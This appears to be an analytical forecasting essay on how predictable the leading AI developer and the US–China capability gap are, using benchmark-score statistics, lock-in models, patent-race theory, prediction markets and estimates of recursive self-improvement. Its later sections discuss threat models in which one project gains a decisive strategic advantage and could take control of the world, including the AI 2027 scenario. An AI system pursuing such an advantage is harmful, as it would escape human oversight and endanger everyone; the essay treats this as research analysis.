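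$$P(A \text{ leads}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where Φ has the same meaning as in the earlier calculation of which of two released models was really better. There, the only uncertainty was measurement error. Here *s* also has to cover everything that could happen before the date, such as a delayed release or a failed training run.

With *s* set at 3 points for illustration, the results are:

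| Expected score gap *d* | Chance that A leads | Best possible average Brier score | Average error of a forecast of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 50% | 0.50 | 2.4 points |
| 1 point | 63% | 0.47 | 2.4 points |
| 3 points | 84% | 0.27 | 2.4 points |
| 5 points | 95% | 0.09 | 2.4 points |
| 8 points | over 99% | 0.01 | 2.4 points |

The forecaster's average error in predicting the gap, shown in the last column, is 2.4 points whether the race is close or not. That is about two months of progress at the ECI's pace of 14 points a year. The leader's name depends only on whether the difference is above or below zero, so an error of 2.4 points can make the forecast name the wrong leader when *d* is 1, but not when *d* is 8.

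When two rivals are close, a forecast of the gap can be useful even if a forecast of the leader's name is not. A planner who can tolerate an error of two months learns something from "they will be within a few months of each other" and almost nothing from a 63% chance that rival A will lead. When the gap is eight points, or about seven months, the name is easier to predict, because the forecaster is almost certain who will lead but still can't say whether the lag will be five months or nine.

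### Is three points a realistic figure?

One way to estimate *s* is to look at how much real gaps change in three months. The table uses scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 and compares each side's best model on the first day of each quarter.

| Date | OpenAI's lead over Anthropic | US lead over China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2025 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 1 April 2025 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 July 2025 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
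| 1 October 2025 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 January 2026 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 1 April 2026 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 1 July 2026 | −0.8 | 8.9 |

The gap between the companies typically changed by 4.0 points a quarter, and the gap between the countries by 2.4 (each figure is the square root of the average squared change). Three points is a fair middle value, although six changes is a small sample and the largest company change, early in 2025, raises the company figure a lot.

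On 1 April 2026 OpenAI was 3.6 points ahead of Anthropic. With *s* at 4, it had an 81% chance of still being ahead on 1 July, but it had lost the lead by then. The United States was 9.2 points ahead of China on the same day in April, nearly four times the typical quarterly change, and it stayed ahead easily. The leading country has been more predictable than the leading company because the gap between the countries is about twice as large on average and changes less.

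The American lead shrank to 5.2 points in July, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then widened again to about nine points in September with GPT-6 Astra. With *s* at 3, a 5.2-point lead means a 96% chance of leading three months later.

The very high percentages may be too high, because real developers make big jumps more often than a normal distribution predicts. Meta's best score rose by 19.5 points on the day it released Muse Spark. With *s* at 3, that is a jump of more than six standard deviations, which should practically never happen. Meta was catching up to a level others had already reached, which is easier than passing everyone. Even so, "over 99%" should be read only as "very likely".

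How far ahead one can forecast depends on how *s* changes over time. If the gap takes an independent random step every quarter, *s* grows with the square root of time, from 3 points after one quarter to 6 after a year and 8.5 after two years. A favourite with an eight-point lead then has a 91% chance of leading in a year and an 83% chance in two. But followers may learn more from the leader when they are far behind, which would pull the gap back towards its usual eight points. If half of any departure from that level disappears each quarter, *s* never exceeds 3.5 and the favourite's chance stays near 99%. Seven quarterly readings are too few to show which description is right, so confidence about which country will lead should fall the further ahead one forecasts.

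### Several equal developers

Now suppose *n* developers are exactly equal. Each one's next score varies independently around the same average with standard deviation σ. (If the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 3, then σ is 3/√2, or 2.1 points.)

| Equal developers | Chance that each leads | Standard deviation of the best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00σ |
| 2 | 50% | 0.83σ |
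| 3 | 33% | 0.75σ |
| 5 | 20% | 0.67σ |
| 10 | 10% | 0.59σ |

Adding developers makes the leader harder to predict but the best score easier to predict. With five evenly matched developers, a forecaster has at most a 20% chance of naming the leader. But the best score is low only if all five do badly at once, so it varies a third less than any one developer's score.

If σ is 2.1 points, the best score among five equal developers would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 scatter around their trend line by about 1.2 points. This agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the real developers aren't equal and the series includes only models that beat the previous record.

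Epoch AI's trend line can also be tested against one later result. Extended from the last record in its data, on 9 June 2026, to 3 September, the line predicts a best score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and scored 166. A forecaster using the line would have been less than a point off without knowing which company would set the record. But this is only one result, and a score three points above or below the prediction would also have fallen within the interval.

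The same effect helps explain why the gap between countries moves less than the gap between companies. A country's score is the highest score among its developers. If each country had three equal contenders, the gap between the countries' best models would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 3 points for the gap between two developers. The quarterly table gives 2.4 points.

### When does a gap become steady?

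Not every gap is predictable. For two equal developers, *d* is zero, and the size of the gap between them (ignoring who is ahead) averages 0.80*s* with a standard deviation of 0.60*s*. With *s* at 3, that is 2.4 points, give or take 1.8. A forecast of the gap is of little use here because it would typically be off by three-quarters of the average gap. With five equal developers, the leader's margin over the runner-up is also hard to predict, since its standard deviation is about five-sixths of its average.

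An average of several gaps is easier to predict than a single gap if the gaps are independent. If each gap has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the average of 12 has a standard deviation of 1.8/√12, or about 0.5 points.

In practice, they aren't independent, because all followers are behind the same leader. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the record rose by 3.2 points and every other company's distance from it grew by 3.2 points that day. Suppose one developer is clearly in front, and its score and the scores of *n* followers each vary independently with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of the followers' average gap is then

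$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

With σ at 2.1, this is 3.0 points for one follower, 2.3 for five and 2.1 for a very large number, because averaging over followers smooths out their ups and downs but not the leader's.

Some shared shocks cancel out. If a new training method spreads to everyone at the same time, all scores rise and the gaps stay the same. But a shock that hits only the followers, such as a new restriction on chips, moves all their gaps together, so averaging over followers doesn't remove it.

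Averaging over time has a similar limit, because today's gap usually involves the same two models as yesterday's. The median record has lasted about seven weeks. If a new reading arrives that often, the average gap over a year between two equal rivals would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That is precise enough for planning, but it applies to the yearly average, not to the gap on a given day.

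### How chance can pick a lasting winner

So far we have assumed that a lucky result in one quarter has no effect on the next. In many markets, though, an early lead helps a company stay ahead. The size of the eventual gap can then be predictable even when the winner is not.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a well-known account of this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). He had worked out the mathematics in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time, choose once and never switch. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also gets better as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience. An observer knows each customer's preference but not the order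 in which the customers will arrive.

Suppose an A-lover values technology A at 10 and B at 8, a B-lover values A at 8 and B at 9, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first everyone follows their own taste, so each new customer raises or lowers A's lead over B by one, like a coin toss. If A gets more than 10 adopters ahead, even B-lovers choose it, because its lead adds more than the 1 point by which they prefer B. From then on A gains every customer. If B gets more than 20 ahead, A-lovers choose it too, and B gains every customer.

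The coin tosses are certain to reach one of these thresholds eventually. A has less far to go, so its chance of winning is about 20/(10 + 20), or two in three. In general, if A wins everyone once it is *a* adopters ahead and B does so once it is *b* ahead,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The observer can therefore predict with certainty that one technology will take the whole market, but can only give odds on which one. Knowing more about customers' tastes wouldn't help, because the order in which customers arrive decides the winner. The winner may be the technology that would have been worse for most people if both had been widely adopted.

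Arthur contrasts this with technologies that get worse or more expensive as more people use them, such as hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first. Customers then move to whichever technology is behind, and the market splits about evenly whatever order they arrive in, so the shares of both technologies are predictable.

The Pólya urn shows how quickly early luck adds up. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back with another of the same colour. In the long run the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Before the first draw, each colour has a 50% chance of ending up with the majority. If the first ball is red, red's chance rises to 75%. If seven of the first ten draws are red, it is 89%.

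In this basic urn, the leading colour may end with 99% of the balls or only 51%. If being ahead gives a stronger advantage, one colour is certain to dominate. For instance, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, one colour eventually gets every draw. A forecaster can be sure of this at the start and still have no better than a 50% chance of guessing which colour it will be.

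Frontier AI hasn't behaved like either of these so far, since the lead on the ECI changed hands ten times after GPT-4. The section "Could one developer pull away from the rest?" discusses whether AI development could become self-reinforcing enough to end these changes of lead. The urn still suggests that names are hardest to predict early, before anyone has built up a lead, so a forecaster who can't name a winner at first may be able to later without becoming more skilful.

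### Eight histories of the same songs

History happens only once, so we usually can't check whether a winner was lucky. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same small market many times.

Two experiments used a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

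The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second experiment's social worlds listed them by number of downloads, which made popular songs much more noticeable.

Salganik and his co-authors measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. To measure unpredictability, they compared a song's share of downloads between worlds. If *m<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of song *i* in world *j*, the unpredictability of that song is its average difference over all 28 pairs of worlds:

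$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{ij} - m_{ik}|$$

In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight social worlds than in the independent group, whose members saw no download counts. A song's share of downloads also differed more between social worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

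Anyone who had seen a few of these worlds could have predicted that a new one would have a few big hits. Knowing the quality of the songs would have ruled some out as winners, but it wouldn't have reliably identified the hits.

Comparing the two experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within each one. Each experiment randomly assigned participants to see the download counts or not, but the two experiments recruited different people. Participants were 36% female in the first and 74% female in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference had a substantial effect.

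*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, tested whether false popularity could become real. Researchers reversed the songs' true popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Most songs' actual popularity then moved towards their false popularity.

These results apply more to which AI company customers will choose than to which will lead a capability ranking. A programmer may pick a model because colleagues use it, just as a visitor picks a song with many downloads. Benchmarks have fixed answers and Arena's votes are blind, so copying other people has little direct effect on either. Popularity could still affect capability indirectly by bringing in money.

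### When does a leader stay ahead?

Developers also react to each other, which the calculations above ignore. Economists studied this in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which companies spend money on research and the first to make a discovery gets the whole prize.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a tiny head start can be enough to end a patent race. In the paper's first example, a company's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and research costs $2 million a month. A beginner with a 1% monthly chance expects to lose $1 million a month, while an experienced company with a 3% chance expects to gain $1 million. The early losses are an investment that pays off for one company but not for two that compete to the end.

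If company A starts a day before B, it will always have one more day of experience. A will therefore be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. B would still face a loss at that point and would quit. Both companies can work this out in advance, so B never starts. B could have made the discovery first by luck, but that chance isn't worth the cost if B can never become the favourite.

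The result changes if a follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen:

- Research has stages. A company that is behind in the first stage may be the first to finish it, and then it becomes the favourite for the second.
- Companies learn of each other's progress late. A follower can speed up and pass the leader before the leader notices. As this delay shrinks to zero, the tiny head start becomes decisive again.

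Both conditions hold in frontier AI. Reasoning models were a new stage, and OpenAI entered it first with o1-mini, moving from behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.6 points ahead of it in September 2024. Companies also hold back their best models for weeks or months, so rivals often don't know how far behind they are. We should therefore expect closely matched companies to keep competing and overtaking each other, as they have so far.

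The theory is less clear about companies further back. In a patent race they should give up, but Meta came back with Muse Spark after its best model was about 25 points below the ECI record in early April 2026. One likely reason is that AI has no finish line so far and second place still earns money, so a follower has more to gain than in a race for one patent.

Forecasting a race depends on whether the leader or the follower tries harder. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A forecaster who could measure those four things could name the winner, but outsiders can measure few of them well for an AI company.

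Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck to the model of a race and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. If this is right, a company that gets ahead tends to get further ahead, so *d* grows and the leader becomes easier to name over time.

However, the similarly titled *Racing with uncertainty* tested the 1987 model in a laboratory experiment and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and the races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. Laboratory participants aren't AI companies, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small lead on the ECI will grow.

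### Are there enough developers to average over?

An insurer can predict how many car accidents there will be next year because thousands of drivers have them more or less independently. China's lag is arguably harder to predict this way because a handful of companies and two governments determine it. Four developers set all 12 Chinese records between January 2025 and July 2026. If the lag has been steady, that may just mean that none of these companies or governments has done anything surprising lately.

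We can test part of this by leaving companies out and recalculating the gap. The next table shows the results for 1 July 2026, using the September scores.

| Left out | Best remaining US model | Best remaining Chinese model | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 8.9 |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 8.2 |
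| Alibaba | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 1.1 |

Leaving out any one company changes the gap by at most 1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress. Leaving out both OpenAI and Anthropic nearly closes it, and lowers the chance that the United States would lead three months later from over 99% to 64% (with *s* at 3). Two weeks after that date, Kimi K3 scored higher than every American model except those from these two companies, and it was still ahead of the other American models in the September data. The real effect would be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the two companies' researchers and chips would have gone to other American developers.

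China depended even more on one company in early 2025. On 1 April 2025, its best model was DeepSeek-R1, and the gap was 4.9 points. Without DeepSeek, the gap would have been 11.2 points. By August 2026, other Chinese companies had models closer to the country's best. On 1 August, leaving out Moonshot AI would have lengthened China's lag from 4.9 months to 7.7. A day later, after Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, leaving out Moonshot would not have changed the lag.

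The lag between countries is the difference between the best of a few American scores and the best of a few Chinese ones, so the objection is right that it is not a true average. The best reply is that this difference can be steady without thousands of independent actors, as long as each country has a second company close behind its first. A failed training run at the leading company then sets its country back only by the gap between the two companies.

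Government decisions, however, can affect several companies at once, leaving no second company to make up for the shock. A US rule that cut off Chinese developers' access to rented chips abroad would hit all of them, and an order to withdraw the best American models could affect several companies. Past variation in the lag is a poor guide to how likely such decisions are, so a forecaster should estimate their chances separately and give a wider range than one based on recent lags alone.

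## Could one developer pull away from the rest?

All the lags measured so far come from years when people did most AI research. If AI systems take over most of that work, a developer with a better model could use it to build the next one faster, and a small lead could grow into a large one. Forecasters usually approach this possibility by asking who will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

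### Who do forecasters expect to reach AGI first?

The website Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers, who don't bet money. Its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened on 7 August 2025. The table shows the odds on two later dates, as they appeared beside another Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*. The first row instead comes from a similar play-money market, Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*.

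| Date | Platform | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Manifold | 20% | 31% (with Microsoft) | 16% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% |

Manifold's traders seem to have moved towards Google too, since The Information later reported that two markets there had Google DeepMind as the favourite.

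Google was still Metaculus' favourite in early June 2026, although Anthropic had won every monthly Arena contract since February and OpenAI held the ECI record. The forecasters were therefore considering more than the current rankings, perhaps including Google's own chips and its income from other businesses. Recent results probably mattered too, because Anthropic gained almost nine points during its run at the top of Arena. The June odds predate the change of leadership at Google DeepMind in August.

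These odds are only slightly more informative than equal odds. If they are well calibrated, their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or about 0.76. Equal odds on the question's six options would score 0.83. Forecasters are much surer about the kind of organisation. In October 2026, those on Metaculus gave an 87% chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit corporation and 11% that it would come from a government project. A well-calibrated 87% has an expected score of 0.23, compared with 0.50 for even odds.

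The timing also makes this question harder to forecast. The same forecasters' median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. On Arena, predicting that the current leader would still lead six months later failed, and this question may require a forecast four years ahead.

There is also no agreed test for AGI. Manifold's question resolves to whoever first achieves human-level AGI and reveals it publicly, or to whoever has made the most progress if nobody has done so by 2030. Its odds therefore partly reflect who traders expect to lead in 2030. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* has a contract that pays if a company explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI. Announcing an "AGI-level" system doesn't count. Traders gave a 64% chance of a qualifying announcement before 2029. A press release could trigger the payout,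 so the contract's price depends on marketing as well as capability.

Markets on the leading country are worse. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* resolves "Yes" if either country announces AGI, so its 60% price doesn't indicate which would be first. In November 2024, Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone?* gave a 34% chance that a Chinese company would develop that AGI. It also gave a 32% chance to a company from the European Union, which had no developer near the frontier, so neither price is very reliable.

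None of these questions is about the size of the winner's lead. One company could reach AGI first, and three rivals could follow within months. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI.

### What acceleration does to a fixed lag

Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, *L* months later. If capability grows exponentially at rate *g*, the leader's advantage is

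$$\frac{C(t)}{C(t-L)} = \frac{e^{gt}}{e^{g(t-L)}} = e^{gL}$$

The date *t* cancels, so the ratio is constant. For example, if capability doubles every seven months, a follower that stays seven months behind always has half the leader's capability.

Now suppose that better AI speeds up research so strongly that each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before. Capability then follows a curve that shoots up towards some date *T*:

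$$C(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}, \qquad \frac{C(t)}{C(t-L)} = \frac{T-t+L}{T-t} = 1 + \frac{L}{T-t}$$

The leader's advantage now depends on how close the leader is to *T*. The last column of the table shows how short the lag would have to be to keep the advantage at 1.6 to 1.

| Leader's distance from *T* | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lag | Lag that keeps the advantage at 1.6 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
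| 24 months | 1.3 to 1 | 14 months |
| 12 months | 1.6 to 1 | 7 months |
| 6 months | 2.2 to 1 | 3.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 to 1 | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 to 1 | 18 days |

A forecaster could predict the lag perfectly here, at seven months throughout, and still miss the change that matters.

The relative gap can also shrink. If progress slows to linear growth, with capability proportional to the time since the start, the follower has half the leader's capability after 14 months and 90% after 70.

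The calculation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the leader and follower move along the same curve, so the follower has equally good researchers and as many chips at each stage, and learns nothing from the leader. It also assumes that capability is a single number with a meaningful zero, which neither the ECI nor Arena provides. The result also depends on the exact curve. With 1/(*T* − *t*)², the leader's advantage would be 64 to 1 when it is one month from *T*.

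Real growth can't reach infinity at *T*, so it must slow before then. If the leader runs into a limit, such as a shortage of chips, the follower reaches the same limit seven months later and the advantage disappears. The advantage would become permanent only if the leader used those months to stop its rivals or to secure something they couldn't obtain later.

### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

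The companies' own figures show that AI now does a good deal of their research work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected several of them:

- Anthropic's engineers, in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- The code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day, counted in lines, rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
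- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these numbers measures how much faster the next model arrives. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, more lines of code aren't necessarily more progress, and OpenAI's figure measures what the company spends.

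Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the effect would have to be. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. What matters is how much the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of people and chips held fixed. If the pace rises by less than 1%, growth fizzles out. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates without further inputs. (The curve in the table above corresponds to a 2% rise.)

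They then rearrange this condition into three quantities that one can try to measure:

$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The slope *k* is the number of ECI points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by one, estimated at 6.5 from data on training compute. With these values, *u*, the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

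To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. If Anthropic's fourfold gain in productivity is real and came entirely from those 16 points, each point added

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point.

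The threshold could be lower or higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would double *r* and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But the three sizes of Llama 3.1 gained at most about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, while a *k* of 6.5 implies 15. Using the Llama figure raises the threshold to about 26%. The loop probably can't sustain itself yet, though the margin of error is wide. Cunningham and colleagues also expect *u* to keep rising as models improve.

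The ECI record gives a rough check. The check assumes that a steady yearly gain in points represents exponential growth, so acceleration should appear as yearly gains that get larger. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was within a point of the earlier straight-line trend. But a single score would not reveal a feedback loop that had only just become strong enough to accelerate progress.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow or short. AI systems are best at problems whose answers a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster. A developer could pull far ahead in software and mathematics while staying level with its rivals in the everyday conversations that Arena measures. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A company that made such an improvement first would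 lead until its rivals matched it.

Forecasters disagreed on how soon this might happen. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines algorithms and chips, would triple its pace by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor, without human help, by the end of 2028. Progress could still slow after that if new ideas become harder to find.

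### How long did leads last in earlier races?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead to take control of the world. He compared the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies that both considered strategically important:

| Technology | Gap between first and second |
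| --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

Half of the gaps lasted four months or less and the other half lasted at least three years, so none was close to the average of 26 months. China's recent lag of about five months on the ECI is close to the shorter gaps. The same country also didn't always lead. The United States built the first atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space.

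Bostrom's argument depends on how these gaps compare with the time AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. The first project would finish before the second began if this took days or weeks, while many projects would go through it together if it took decades. If it took somewhere in between, the leader could still pull away because its progress would accelerate. In his example, a project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival six months behind would reach the point of self-improvement in month 15, three months after the leader had reached superintelligence.

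Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence to arrive 28 months after a weak form of AGI, with a range of 8 to 117 months. If the gap were 28 months, a developer five months behind the leader would be well into the transition before the leader finished it, although most of the change might come at the end, as in Bostrom's example.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave the opposing view in Katja Grace's (2014) *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on the book. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them, and that a small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That number is less reassuring now that budgets have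 grown, because by the same arithmetic a developer that spends $100 billion would need a 100-fold gain.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a project doesn't have to out-research the world, because every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. Say the world publishes 100 discoveries a month, the leader keeps 10 more to itself and the runner-up keeps 8. After a year the leader has 1,320 and the runner-up 1,296. The leader's advantage grows by two discoveries every month, even though it made less than a tenth of the total.

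In proportion, though, that advantage stays below 2%, so secrecy alone wouldn't let the leader pull away. Kokotajlo's case depends on discoveries speeding up further discoveries while leaks stay slow. He argued that spying and leaking depend on people and institutions, which wouldn't become 10 or 100 times faster just because research did. He thought a lead equivalent to 30 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution would be decisive, and gave at least a 30% chance that some project could get that far ahead. But he expected spies and leaks to narrow a one-year lead to six months. If research ran 10 to 100 times faster, six months of it would equal 5 to 50 years at the old speed, and the lower end of that range is well short of his threshold.

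Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain's AI systems make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by September 2027 about 50 times faster. At that speed, a two-month lag equals about eight years of progress at the old pace. The scenario illustrates how a lead could grow while the lag in months stays short, but it assumes the strong feedback that Cunningham and colleagues did not find.

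### What could keep followers close?

In the earlier table, the leader's advantage stays at 1.6 to 1 only if the follower cuts its lag from seven months to 18 days within 11 months. DeepSeek took 4.3 months to pass o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Copying at that speed is fast enough for today's growth, but much too slow for the last months before *T*.

Distillation could be faster, but a rival needs access to the leader's model. Followers can also use the leader's released models in their own research, so the leader's edge comes mainly from the models it keeps private. An accelerating developer would have good reason to keep its best models private for longer, but it would lose sales, and it may need that income to buy chips.

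Researchers who change jobs carry ideas with them, as Google's Luke Sernau complained in 2023. Fewer ideas could spread this way as AI does more of the work. Bostrom pointed out that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

Stealing a finished AI model can close a gap in a day, but stolen knowledge alone achieves much less, as the Soviet bomb project shows. *Notes on Dark Sun* describes how spies helped the project and how the United States had sent the Soviet Union large amounts of material as wartime aid, yet the Soviet Union still needed four years to match the American bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts how American officials became obsessed with predicting that delay. Even a thief with a finished AI model would need chips to run it, and China has far fewer of those than the United States.

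Governments could also hold the leader back. Christiano thought an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's. The US order on Claude Fable 5 was far milder, but it showed how quickly a government can act.

The effect of a slowdown depends on who takes part. If the leader stops alone, a follower seven months behind catches up in seven months. If everyone stops, the lag and the leader's advantage stay the same, unless followers narrow them by copying the leader in the meantime. Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026 did not get everyone to stop. A rule that held everyone to steady exponential growth would also keep the advantage at its size when the rule began. In the toy model, the advantage would stay at 1.6 to 1 if the rule began when the leader was a year from *T*, and at 8 to 1 if it began 11 months later.
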